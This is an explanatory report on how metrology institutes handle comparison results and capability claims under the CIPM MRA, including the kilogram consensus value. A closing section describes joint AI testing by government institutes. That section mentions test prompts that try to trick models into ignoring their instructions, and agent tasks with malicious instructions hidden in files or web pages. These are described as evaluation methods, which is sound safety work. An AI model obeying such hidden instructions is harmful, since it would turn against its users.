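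| Delete the claim | Withdraws it permanently | PTB has to submit a new claim if it wants to offer the service again under the arrangement |

If the plan does not solve the problem within six months of the problem being detected, EURAMET has to ask the JCRB's executive secretary to grey out the claim. The database sends the institute a warning when a claim has been greyed out for more than four years, and the claim is deleted after five years.

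An institute can enlarge its uncertainty quickly because the other regions do not have to review the change. But if PTB later wants to return to 0.030 mg, the claim must go through both rounds of review again. An institute therefore has a reason to look for the cause before it enlarges its uncertainty.

The length committee adds a step after the final report, in which the pilot normally writes an Executive Report that compares each institute's results with its claims and lists the corrective actions. If an institute does nothing, according to Lewis and Eves, the request for action passes from the pilot to the working-group chair, the region's quality committee, the Consultative Committee and finally the JCRB.

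### The photometry committee's rule

The photometry committee specifies the smallest uncertainty an institute may claim after a comparison. In the guidelines published by BIPM, the minimum depends on the deviation d, its expanded uncertainty U, and the expanded uncertainty U_lab that the institute stated for its own result:

- If |d| is smaller than U, the claim must be at least U_lab.
- If |d| is larger than U, the claim must be at least U_lab + (|d| − U).

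In the gauge block example, laboratory A deviated by −1.1 nm with U = 3.1 nm, so it may claim its stated uncertainty of 4 nm. Laboratory E deviated by 8.9 nm with U = 4.7 nm, so its deviation exceeded U by 4.2 nm. The smallest uncertainty it may claim rises from 4 nm to 8.2 nm, and it must add a meaningful component to its uncertainty budget to explain the increase.

This minimum is slightly low. If E had stated 8.2 nm in the comparison, the expanded uncertainty of its deviation would have been 8.6 nm, still less than 8.9 nm. E would have needed to state about 8.5 nm to pass.

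A photometry comparison may cover many wavelengths, and a few results will fall outside their limits by chance. The committee ignores up to one point in 20, provided that the outliers show no pattern. As printed, the exception applies only to points more than three standard uncertainties out. This is probably a misprint for less than three, since larger deviations are harder to attribute to chance. An institute also cannot use a comparison as evidence if the report states that some source of error makes the comparison unable to support claims. Such a statement has a similar effect to Frahm and Wright's "inconclusive" verdict.

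The guidelines apply to new claims. They do not cover existing claims that a new comparison contradicts, or how far results extend beyond the points compared.

### What happened after CCT-K9

CCT-K9 gives a real case of published claims that a comparison contradicted. Bojkovski sets the results at the zinc point beside the institutes' claims. Five of the 13 deviations were larger than their expanded uncertainties, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The last column below applies the photometry rule for illustration, assuming that each institute stated the same uncertainty in the comparison as in its published claim. All figures are in millikelvin:

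| Institute | Deviation | U | Published claim | Minimum under the photometry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL (Netherlands) | 2.53 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 2.39 |
| NPL (United Kingdom) | −1.78 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 2.04 |
| PTB (Germany) | 1.69 | 1.23 | 1.3 | 1.76 |
| NMIA (Australia) | −1.07 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| LNE-Cnam (France) | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 1.15 |

LNE-Cnam's claimed uncertainty is close enough to remain unchanged. VSL's would have to increase to more than two and a half times its current value, and NPL's to more than twice.

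The regions organised more comparisons and investigated possible sources of the differences. In May 2026, about three years after the CCT-K9 report, the thermometry committee's working group concluded that this work confirmed the existing claims, although some of the results had been problematic.

The conclusion may be right, since the CCT-K9 measurements date from 2011 to 2015 and an institute could have found and removed an error since then. But Bojkovski gives no figures from the additional comparisons, so an outsider cannot check whether they were as demanding as CCT-K9. If they were less demanding, they are weak grounds for setting aside a deviation of 2.53 mK. The episode also took far longer than the six months the CIPM allows for solving such a problem.

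### How many claims are greyed out

In May 2026, 33 temperature claims were greyed out and 3,126 were published. Of the greyed-out claims, Cuba's institute had eight, Finland's seven, the United States' six, India's and Vietnam's four each, Norway's three and Bulgaria's one. None belonged to the five institutes in the table above. NIST matched the reference value at the zinc point almost exactly, but at least one of its claims for the same kind of thermometer was greyed out.

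Bojkovski lists these claims without saying why they were greyed out. BIPM attributes most greying out to a failure to meet the acceptance criteria, but an institute may also have suspended a service. The dates suggest that many of the 33 had little to do with individual comparisons. All eight of Cuba's entries date from 10 March 2026 and all seven of Finland's from 5 June 2024. Finland's include thermocouples, radiation thermometers and fixed-point cells, and one bad result would be unlikely to affect all of these. A move to new premises, the loss of staff or a lapse in the quality system would be a more likely explanation. The count of greyed-out claims is therefore a poor measure of how strictly the regions act on discrepant results.

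Deletions are equally ambiguous. Some chemistry institutes deleted several claims and replaced them with a few broader ones.

Claims are harder to remove when the only problem is that their evidence is old. According to BIPM's *CCQM Workshop on support and review of CMCs* (2026), the chemistry committee reviews old claims every year, but each institute is responsible for its own. The working group found that it had no formal way to force an institute to update a claim. Only institutes can use the database's greying-out function, so the group can advise them and check a year later whether they have acted. One proposal would let users formally challenge a claim, as they already can in JCTLM, a database for laboratory medicine.

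### What the public database leaves out

Greyed-out claims disappear from the public website, so a regulator who searches for one cannot tell whether the institute withdrew it last month or never made it. Registered users can see the records, and BIPM has extended the database's programming interface, which lets other software query it, to include them. According to Bojkovski, the new version also covers archived and deleted claims. Few regulators, however, are likely to write such a query.

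In a passage that Lewis and Eves quote, the 1999 arrangement required the list of capabilities to note any significant unresolved deviation, and the institute then had to withdraw the claim or enlarge its uncertainty. The 2024 guidelines do not include such a note among the responses to a discrepant result. The comparison report is public, so a determined reader can still compare an institute's results with its claims. The length committee's Executive Reports, which make this comparison, are available only to the participants and the committee.

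The number of published claims shown on the front page fell from 26,448 around 10 November 2026 to 26,436 on 30 November, the same day BIPM announced a revised Finnish claim. The page does not show which claims disappeared or why.

Even a visible entry can be hard to interpret. Chemistry institutes use two conventions for stating how uncertainty varies over a range, and the database does not show which one applies. Users also cannot readily see whether a recent comparison supports a claim. EURAMET proposed recording successive validations in the database, and in 2025 the JCRB asked its executive secretary to prepare a proposal on how to show users what keeps the claims valid.

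## The kilogram comparisons since the 2019 redefinition

Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, and any institute with a suitable experiment may realise it. The mass committee (CCM) has compared these experiments three times in the CCM.M-K8 series of key comparisons. Unlike the results of ordinary key comparisons, these results also determine the mass unit that institutes pass on to their customers.

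Institutes use two methods. In a Kibble balance, the force on a current-carrying coil in a magnetic field balances the weight of an object. Staff then move the coil through the field and measure the voltage it generates. The mass is voltage times current, divided by the acceleration of gravity times the coil's speed, and quantum standards tie the electrical quantities to the Planck constant. (China's institute, NIM, uses a variant called a joule balance.)

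The X-ray crystal density method determines the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by counting its atoms. Staff measure the sphere's volume and the spacing of the atoms in its crystal, and calculate the number of atoms from these. They multiply this number by the mass of one atom, known in terms of the Planck constant, and add the mass of the oxide and other layers on the surface.

### Why institutes do not use their own kilograms

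According to Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2020), in *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations*, the eight measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017, before the redefinition, were statistically inconsistent. Two of the most precise, from NIST's Kibble balance and an international silicon-sphere project, differed by four combined standard uncertainties. The group that chose the constant's value multiplied all the stated uncertainties by 1.7. Stock and Davidson (2020), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, point out that this gave a best value for the constant but did not make the experiments agree.

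Since the redefinition fixed the Planck constant, experiments that would previously have disagreed about its value disagree about mass instead. In the 2021 comparison, Canada's institute, NRC, would have assigned the same weight about 50 µg more than Germany's, PTB. If each had calibrated customers' weights from its own experiment, the kilogram would have differed between the two countries. To prevent such differences, the CCM had asked institutes in 2017 to use an agreed "consensus value" until the scatter in their results became compatible with the stated uncertainties. *Update from CCM WG-M* (Stock, 2021) reproduces the request.

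### How the comparison works

Each participant uses its experiment to determine the mass of one or two of its own one-kilogram standards, then sends them to BIPM. To qualify, a participant needs a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed publication describing the experiment. BIPM weighs the standards against one another and against its own platinum-iridium standards, mostly in a vacuum, where no buoyancy correction is needed. In the latest round, it measured 468 mass differences and calculated all the masses in a single fit. For most standards, this process added only about 1.5 µg of uncertainty.

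Participants weigh their standards before and after the trip to BIPM, which corrects each result by half the observed change because nobody knows when the change happened. BIPM pilots the comparison and also takes part with its own Kibble balance. A support group includes an expert from each of NPL and the Danish institute DFM, neither of which had an experiment in the comparison.

BIPM expresses the results as offsets from the mass unit that its working standards maintain, which represents the mass of the old international prototype. A reference value of −10 µg means that the mass of a 1 kg object is, on average, 10 µg lower when determined from the experiments than when determined from BIPM's standards.

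### Three rounds

All three rounds used the weighted mean as the reference value and passed the chi-squared test. Masses in the table are in micrograms (billionths of a kilogram).

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Standard uncertainties of the results | 12 to 107 | 11 to 108 | 12 to 54 |
| Reference value | −18.8 | −15.2 | −10.7 |
| Its standard uncertainty | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
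| Chi-squared total (limit) | 7.8 (12.6) | 8.9 (15.5) | 5.5 (16.9) |
| NRC's deviation (U) | 15.4 (18.1) | 19.0 (16.7) | 20.2 (19.8) |
| PTB's deviation (U) | −21.0 (20.9) | −31.1 (24.3) | −7.8 (24.1) |
| NRC minus PTB (U) | 37 (35) | 50 (36) | 28 (36) |

In the 2019 comparison, BIPM, NIST, NRC and Korea's KRISS used Kibble balances, NIM used its joule balance, and PTB and Japan's NMIJ used silicon spheres. Only PTB's result was discrepant, by a small margin. Pandemic travel restrictions kept BIPM from returning the standards of KRISS, NIM and NMIJ in time for the stability check, so BIPM assumed that they had changed by about as much as the others. The published chi-squared total is too high because Stock and colleagues divided each deviation by its own uncertainty instead of the uncertainty of the result. The formula they used in later comparisons gives about 5.2.

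In the 2021 comparison, France's LNE, Switzerland's METAS and Türkiye's UME joined with Kibble balances, and KRISS did not take part. NRC and PTB, which had the smallest uncertainties and held 44 % and 27 % of the weight respectively, were now both discrepant, on opposite sides of the reference value. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2023), in *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations*, call it "problematic" that two discrepant results dominate the reference value. The reference value would have been about −4 µg without PTB, about −30 µg without NRC, and about −15 µg without both, almost exactly the published value. The chi-squared test did not reveal the discrepancies because the other seven results were close to the mean relative to their uncertainties.

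The comparison also lost the use of two travelling standards. One METAS standard became 48 µg lighter for unknown reasons. NIM remeasured one of its standards in the joule balance and got a value 85 µg higher than the first time.

*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026), which BIPM published on 20 February 2026, reports the newest round, from 2024. The new participant, CMS/ITRI of Chinese Taipei, used a silicon sphere. Its result did not count towards the reference value because Chinese Taipei is an Associate, not a Member State. The result would have added little independent evidence anyway, since PTB had supplied the values for the sphere's core and calibrated the reference samples for measuring its surface.

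NRC was just outside its limit, PTB was well inside, and the two agreed for the first time. NIST had halved its uncertainty to 13.5 µg, mainly by investigating the dark uncertainty in its budget and reducing it from 24 µg to 9 µg. The three institutes now each had between 20 % and 30 % of the weight, so no single institute could move the reference value as far as before.

PTB's result improved partly because its staff corrected an error in their X-ray fluorescence measurements of the layers on PTB's spheres. The software had overestimated the background in the X-ray spectra, which made the layers seem too light. The correction added about 15 µg to PTB's result and reduced the gap to NRC from about 43 µg to 28 µg. PTB concluded that the same error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results, but the published values have not changed, as the rules require. A second PTB anomaly remains unexplained.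 In all three rounds, PTB and BIPM disagreed about the mass difference between the two standards PTB sent, by 24, 14 and 12 µg.

One of NIM's two standards was again excluded, after its result differed from the other's by 195 µg. NIM found no error, but it agreed with BIPM to exclude the standard on the hypothesis that its mass had changed between the joule balance measurement and the first stability check. Both measurements took place at NIM, so the result might have been kept under a stricter reading of CIPM's rule on withdrawals.

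### Computing the consensus value

After each round, a CCM task group takes the simple mean of the three most recent reference values. Averaging three rounds keeps the result from jumping when one experiment changes. The first calculation had only one key comparison, so it also used the old prototype, last measured in 2014, and a pilot study from 2016.

| Consensus value | Offsets averaged (µg) | Mean (µg) |
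|---|---|---|
| First, used from February 2021 | 0 (prototype), +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019) | −2.1 |
| Second, used from early 2023 | +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021) | −7.2 |
| Third, by the same rule | −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021), −10.7 (2024) | −14.9 |

The offsets are comparable only if BIPM's working standards preserve the same unit from one round to the next. BIPM uses six of its 12 working standards for everyday work, three once a year, and three only every five years, after cleaning. In 2019, comparison with the cleaned standards showed that the others had gained about 9 µg from contamination since 2014, and BIPM now corrects for the gain each year.

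BIPM (2023) told institutes to lower their mass unit by 7 µg relative to the old prototype, or by 5 µg if they had already adopted the first consensus value. A weight of 1 kg plus 100 µg on the prototype's scale became 1 kg plus 93 µg. The third consensus value will be lower again because the high 2016 value drops out of the average, even though the 2024 reference value is closer to the prototype than the two before it.

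BIPM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), written before the 2024 report was final, gives −12 µg as the expected third value but does not show the calculation. Raising PTB's 2019 and 2021 results by 15 µg, the correction PTB has since found, would also give about −12 µg, though this may be a coincidence.

The CCM set the standard uncertainty of the consensus value at 20 µg, which is typical of a mature experiment. Statistics alone would have given 6 µg for the first value, but that figure ignores how much the experiments' results had shifted. Customers' uncertainty is therefore at least 20 µg, or 40 µg expanded, and any instability in the institute's own standards adds to it. The 0.030 mg in the steel-weight example would be too small today. When the first value took effect, the published claims of 31 institutes were adjusted in the BIPM's database. The second value required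 no further changes.

### What would end the practice

The consensus value remains in use until the CCM decides that the experiments agree well enough. One of its criteria is that at least five experiments give consistent results in two consecutive key comparisons. After that decision, institutes would calibrate weights from their own experiments and state their own uncertainties.

On one reading, the institutes have already met this criterion. Seven of them were consistent with the reference value in both 2021 and 2024, and Stock and colleagues found each institute's results consistent across the three rounds. But LNE was 63 µg from the reference value in 2021 and counted as consistent only because its U was 216 µg. Of the seven, only NIST and NMIJ had standard uncertainties below 25 µg in 2024. NRC, which has the smallest uncertainty, was outside its limit in both years.

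Ending the practice now would also pass differences between countries on to customers, who do not see them at present. Based on the 2024 results, a kilogram from NRC would differ by 28 µg from one from PTB and by 61 µg from one from METAS. Both differences are within their expanded uncertainties.

### The comparison sets the unit

In an ordinary key comparison, the reference value is used only to compare results. An institute that deviates from it keeps its own standard, and its customers' certificates include the deviation until the institute corrects it. In the kilogram series, every institute uses the consensus value for its calibrations, whatever its own result. NRC's deviation of 20 µg therefore applies to its experiment, and the weights it calibrates for customers are on the same scale as PTB's.

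This gives each stated uncertainty more influence than usual. If an institute with 44 % of the weight is wrong by 15 µg, it moves the reference value by 6.6 µg. The consensus value moves by 2.2 µg if the error lasts one round, and by 6.6 µg if the institute keeps the same error and weight for three rounds. The CCM does not limit such weights with a cut-off, as the photometry committee does. It also treats the silicon results as independent, although NMIJ and PTB both rely on earlier measurements by the same international project.

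Stock and Davidson, who help run the scheme, warned that the first consensus value, only 2 µg from the prototype, hid a 31 µg fall in the average of the experiments between 2016 and 2019. PTB's result had fallen by 46 µg, mostly because of a new silicon crystal and new measurements of its atomic spacing and surface. NIST's had fallen by 60 µg for unknown reasons. An error common to all the experiments would now affect every institute's customers.

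The practice also prevents the best laboratories from passing their lower uncertainties on to customers. NRC and NIST have standard uncertainties of 12 and 13.5 µg in their own experiments but must currently state at least 20 µg on customers' certificates.

The CCM's task group defends the consensus value as "effectively the world's best estimate of the SI kg" and notes that the adjustments so far are insignificant for most users. The episodes that worry the critics also support this defence. If NIST had calibrated weights from its own experiment, its customers' kilogram would have shifted by 60 µg between 2016 and 2019, whereas the first consensus value moved by 2 µg. PTB's surface-layer mistake would likewise have added an error of about 15 µg to every German calibration, but it moved the second consensus value by only about 3 µg because it was averaged with the other results.

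That protection seems worth the larger uncertainty while experimental results still change by tens of micrograms. BIPM says that in the final phase institutes will work from their own validated experiments under the normal terms of the arrangement. A mistake like PTB's would then reach customers in full until a comparison or the institute's own checks exposed it.

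## Origins of the 1999 arrangement and the review of 2015

National institutes compared their standards for decades before 1999, often to check a new scientific result, but they had no common programme for deciding which quantities to compare or which countries should take part. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) explains how trade made this inadequate. Henson was BIPM's director of international liaison when he wrote it, so he was writing as an insider.

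### "Traceable to NIST"

Many regulators in the United States required an instrument's calibration to be traceable to NIST and did not accept traceability to the SI through another country's institute. Foreign manufacturers therefore had to spend time and money on NIST calibrations, and NIST had to serve a growing number of customers from abroad.

From the early 1980s, the institutes of the major trading nations signed bilateral agreements with NIST, often after comparing standards with it. NIST then advised American regulators, often case by case, and each regulator decided whether to accept foreign calibrations.

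The CIPM noticed this trend by 1983, but it was reluctant to intervene in what it considered a matter between pairs of sovereign states. It could see that the approach would become impractical as more countries took part. Covering every pair of the 38 states that joined in 1999 would have taken 703 agreements, and small countries lacked the trade to persuade a large institute to give them priority. The CIPM was discussing modest forms of central coordination by 1986, but it took another decade to agree on one.

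### Who wanted a worldwide arrangement

Laboratory accreditation spread quickly in Europe in the early 1990s and then worldwide. An accredited laboratory has to show that a competent body calibrated its equipment. Accreditors therefore needed to know which national institutes could justify their claims, and their international association, ILAC, asked for a database.

The regional metrology organisations were also growing. The Asia-Pacific organisation dates from 1980, the European one from 1987 and the American one from 1988. They ran comparisons for members that could not take part at the highest level, and they needed a way to link the results to the CIPM's comparisons.

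Governments cut tariffs in the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–1994), which made other barriers more conspicuous. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade came into force in 1995. NIST's press release *Global Accord To Strengthen Measurement Links Across Borders*, issued on the day of the signing, cited an OECD estimate that standards and regulations affect 80 % of world trade in finished products. Exporters sometimes had to repeat tests because nobody could link the measurements of the exporting and importing countries.

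NIST called itself a strong proponent of such links, and it developed and tested the first version of the comparison database. It was among the main advocates of accepting other institutes' certificates, and it had a practical reason, since American regulators' insistence on NIST certificates was adding to its workload.

### Drafting and signing

The CIPM outlined a resolution in 1994, and the General Conference adopted it in October 1995. BIPM then consulted the institute directors, who would have to sign the arrangement. The main elements were in place by the CIPM's 1996 meeting, but the details took three more years. Henson mentions several difficulties:

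- **Peer review.** Many institutes were not used to having foreign colleagues routinely examine their capabilities, and some took time to accept it.
- **Quality systems.** Not every institute accepted ISO Guide 25, the standard for calibration laboratories at the time. The final text's choice between outside accreditation and another route looks like a compromise.
- **Reference values.** The drafters had to reconsider how to set a reference value and what "equivalence" meant.

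Henson does not name the institutes on either side of these arguments.

Directors representing 38 states and two international organisations signed the arrangement on 14 October 1999, during the General Conference. The Metre Convention then had 48 member states. The General Conference reasoned in its resolution (CGPM, 1999) that recognition of a country's calibration and testing services has to start with its national institute, because those services depend on it. It invited governments to encourage their other authorities to accept the results, but did not require this.

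The CIPM also consulted the World Trade Organization, because an arrangement open only to members of the Metre Convention could have become a trade barrier. The General Conference therefore created the status of Associate, with a subscription as low as a tenth of the minimum for a member. In 2011 it raised this lower limit to a fifth. It also increased the subscriptions of long-standing Associates that had reached a certain level of participation in the arrangement but chose not to join the Convention.

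### Growth since 1999

*Practical Experience of the CIPM MRA* (Redgrave, 2006) describes the transition period of the first years from the point of view of NPL. Only a minority of institutes had a formal quality system in 1999, and agreeing on a common vocabulary for calibration services took longer than expected. The institutes also used older comparisons to fill the database. About a fifth of the 470 key comparisons registered by May 2004 predated the signing, and the institutes could use these to support claims under the label "provisional equivalence".

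The table combines counts from Henson, Thomas (2010) and BIPM:

| Date | Participants | Key comparisons | Supplementary comparisons | Published claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | 40 | – | – | – |
| May 2004 | – | 470 | – | over 17,000 |
| Late 2009 | – | 664 | 218 | over 21,000 |
| September 2010 | – | – | – | 23,194 |
| Spring 2015 | 250 | 898 | 421 | 23,969 |
| December 2025 | 258 | 1,259 | 751 | 26,157 |
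| Early November 2026 | 263 | 1,288 | 783 | 26,446 |

The 1999 figure counts only signatories, while the later figures include designated institutes. The number of claims is also an imperfect measure of what institutes can do. In late 2004 the European institutes began combining many electrical claims into a single table of uncertainties, which reduced the number of claims but not the information in the database.

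### What the arrangement is worth

BIPM commissioned the consultants KPMG to estimate the arrangement's economic effect, and CIPM's *Evolving Needs for Metrology in Trade, Industry and Society* (2003) summarises the results. KPMG surveyed the institutes and interviewed leading organisations. It estimated that the arrangement saves an institute about €75,000 on establishing and maintaining mutual recognition with one other institute, and put the total saving at about €85 million a year.

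The €85 million is roughly what 34 institutes would save if each had separate arrangements with the 33 others (34 × 33 × €75,000 = €84 million). But the institutes had far fewer agreements than that before 1999, and CIPM itself described recognition on this scale by bilateral agreements as "hopelessly expensive". Most of the money would never have been spent, so the figure is better understood as the cost of a hypothetical alternative than as a saving in anyone's budget.

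The trade estimate is weaker still. Twenty-eight signatory countries exported goods worth about €4.2 trillion to one another in 2000. CIPM assumed that the arrangement yields a net benefit of 0.1 % of this trade, or €4.2 billion a year. It gave no evidence for the 0.1 %, and assuming 0.01 % would have given €420 million. CIPM presented these figures to governments while asking them for a larger BIPM budget.

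The CIPM cites studies of measurement in general that report much larger benefits, such as £5 billion a year for the United Kingdom. Those studies cover the whole national measurement system and cannot isolate the effect of mutual recognition.

Individual cases are more convincing, although they too come from an interested party. Henson reports three that the Korean institute, KRISS, collected. In one, a Korean manufacturer was building two offshore platforms for an oil consortium in Russia. About 10,000 measuring instruments on the platforms were under Russian state control and had to be traceable to Russia's national standards. The Russian institute VNIIMS accepted calibration in Korea because both countries took part in the arrangement, which saved $16 million. A similar project for an oil company in the United States saved $11 million, and a Mexican maker of car parts with an Indian customer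 saved $5 million. In all three cases the savings came from calibrations that the arrangement made unnecessary, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

### The directors' complaints

The institutes had expected the workload to be heavy at the start, but not to stay heavy. As early as 2006, Redgrave called the level of activity unsustainable. Europe had run more than 100 comparisons in seven years, and NPL had taken part in about two thirds of them. Popular comparisons could have more than 20 participants, and few institutes had the staff and equipment to pilot them. Some claims took years to reach publication.

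The same complaint came up in 2009 at a symposium for the arrangement's tenth anniversary. Henson explains that new fields such as chemistry, new institutes, and established institutes with wider ambitions added to the work, which fell mostly on a few leading laboratories. A JCRB workshop in March 2013 made the review of claims somewhat more efficient. That October, a meeting of directors and government representatives concluded that the whole arrangement needed a review, and in November 2014 the General Conference asked the CIPM to carry one out.

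A workshop on 13 and 14 October 2015 set the terms of the review. According to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), the total effort was not to rise above its level at the time and was to fall where possible. The participants also wanted the effort spent on comparisons and claims to depend on the risk and complexity of each case, and did not seek to reduce the number of comparisons for its own sake.

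The workshop appointed a working group, chaired by the CIPM's president, Barry Inglis, with members from every region and from large, medium and small institutes. The group met in March 2016 and published nine recommendations, divided into 28 parts, on 23 August.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Limit worldwide ring comparisons to about three institutes per region | CIPM included the limit in its 2021 guidelines |
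| Plan comparisons years ahead, including when to repeat them | The Consultative Committees had begun strategic planning in 2013 |
| Rebuild the database and consider putting the review of claims on the same platform | BIPM launched the new database on 29 October 2019 |
| Write fewer, broader claims | Some institutes did, while others kept adding claims |
| Match the depth of review to the risk of an error | Chemistry kept its full review |
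| Judge an institute by the share of its services that claims cover, instead of by the number of claims | BIPM still shows the number of claims on the database's front page |
| Train pilots, writers and reviewers | BIPM offers online courses and added one for pilots in 2025 |

Henson and Guliyeva report in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* that institutes and committees had largely completed the work by the end of 2018, apart from the database. The old system required staff to transfer data by hand between review and publication. On 2 April 2020, BIPM published the first claim to pass through the new platform from submission to publication. Henson and Guliyeva conclude from this that reviews are now far quicker, but a single claim supports this only weakly.

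The review also led BIPM to consolidate the 27 supporting documents that had accumulated under the arrangement. BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) announced that six new ones, three on policy and three giving guidance, replaced them on 11 January 2021. The six include the guidelines on comparisons and on capability claims that institutes now follow.

The recommendation on risk went furthest for claims. The working group wanted each Consultative Committee to decide when a second review by other regions was necessary, and to avoid it where the risk was low. The chemistry committee had already decided in April 2016 to keep the second review because some regions lacked the necessary experts. Some claims now "slip through" because no region volunteers to review them, but nobody has judged these claims low-risk.

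The working group asked the committees for long-term timetables of comparisons and wanted them to interpret each result as widely as was technically reasonable, so that one comparison could support more claims. It did not propose a formal test of risk for comparisons.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the CIPM decided to stop publishing comparison reports in *Metrologia*, the journal it founded in 1965. CIPM's *Proceedings of Session III of the 113th meeting* (2024) gives two reasons. The reports, which appeared in the journal's Technical Supplement, seemed to raise its share of uncited papers in citation databases, and publishing them elsewhere would remove a step that involved the journal's commercial partner. The move to BIPM's website took effect on 1 December 2025, and the older reports remain in the supplement. Pilots now submit reports through an online form instead of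 a Word file, but BIPM kept the structure, content and main steps the same. The change should therefore speed up publication more than it reduces the pilot's work.

The JCRB's members also voted unanimously to skip the meeting due in March 2025, and the regions sent written reports instead. At the September meeting, in Uzbekistan, the committee discussed a follow-up of comparisons more than five years old. The BIPM then updated three of the six documents, including the guidelines on comparisons.

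### Did the load fall?

Institutes registered about 82 comparisons a year from late 2009 to spring 2015, of which 44 were key comparisons. From then until November 2026 they registered about 64 a year, of which 33 were key comparisons. Since every comparison needs a pilot, this fall of about a fifth probably eased the load somewhat on the institutes that do most of the piloting. The review does not explain the whole decline, because the rate had begun to slip before 2015, after the committees started strategic planning, and the pandemic disrupted several years.

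The number of claims grew by about 170 a year between September 2010 and spring 2015, and by about 210 a year after that. Claims per participant rose from 96 to 101. Growth had already slowed sharply before the review, partly because the European institutes moved all their electrical claims into tables in 2013.

The trend differs between fields. BIPM (2025) counted claims by field in June 2025, which allows a comparison with Henson's figures:

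| Field | March 2015 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 14,180 | 16,015 | +13 % |
| Chemistry and biology | 5,767 | 6,436 | +12 % |
| Ionizing radiation | 4,022 | 3,714 | −8 % |

The working group had asked the ionizing radiation committee to optimise the number of claims, and thought it logical to group similar radionuclides and neutron energies. The fall in the number of claims is consistent with that advice, although institutes may have deleted claims for other reasons.

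Reviewing claims is still a large task. In 2025 BIPM's system processed about 4,468 claims, equivalent to a sixth of the database, and BIPM published 1,425. Activity has fallen in some fields. Approved mass claims fell from 147 in 2021 to 48 in 2024, though adjustments for the new kilogram may have inflated the 2021 figure. New and revised chemistry claims fell from 720 in BIPM's 2025 review cycle to 311 in the 2026 cycle, but one year's drop does not establish a trend.

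The workshop's target was total effort, which would have to be measured in staff time, and none of these counts measure that. For example, a worldwide comparison with fewer participants is easier to pilot, but the institutes it leaves out need a regional comparison, which also needs a pilot. Henson and Guliyeva described the evaluation of the reforms as "largely qualitative so far".

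## Joint tests run by government AI institutes

The AI institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore test advanced AI models for their governments. In late 2024, they gave the same model the same school maths problems to find out how to run such tests together. Singapore's first score was 6.5 percentage points below the American one.

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members confirmed the new name and a narrower mandate in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK coordinates the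 Network.

NIST had already dropped "safety" from the American member's name in 2025, when it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). NIST houses both this institute and the country's measurement standards.

### Who ran what

The Network has published three joint exercises. Only tests that several institutes ran can show whether they agree:

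| Exercise | Test | Who ran the models | Does it show whether institutes agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | GSM8K, school maths | US, UK, Singapore | Yes |
| | SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | US, UK, Singapore | Partly, since they chose different prompts |
| | MMMLU, questions in 14 languages | US | No |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Harmful requests in Japanese | Singapore, Japan | It could, but the main findings give no difference |
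| | The same in Mandarin | Singapore, Australia | As for Japanese |
| | The same in eight other languages | Singapore | No |
| Agents, July 2025 | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | No |
| | Computer security | UK, EU, Australia | No, since the analysis pools their results |

The pilot used Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy for current models. This did not matter to them because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing. Their technical staff met every week and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

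*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual exercise. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language and measured the share of acceptable answers. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the published versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion, so it is unclear which model the institutes tested as Mistral Large.

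Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and the other institutes helped translate the prompts and graded the answers. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. These repeats came closest to a comparison between institutes, but the main findings do not include the differences from Singapore's results.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Canada, France and Korea did not repeat it either. Kenya had a larger part in the agent exercise, where it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

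An AI agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, while others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A model passed if it behaved safely.

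For the computer security tests, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on public sets of 40 and 79 puzzles. They fixed a common baseline:

- a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word),
- ten attempts at each puzzle,
- a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes,
- the same two tools for running commands and programs.

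Each institute then varied different settings. Seah and colleagues analysed all the results with one statistical model. It has terms for the puzzle, the AI model, the temperature, the token limit, the prompt and the tools, but none for the institute. If Australia's computers had produced lower scores than the UK's, the difference could have appeared as an effect of whichever setting Australia was varying.

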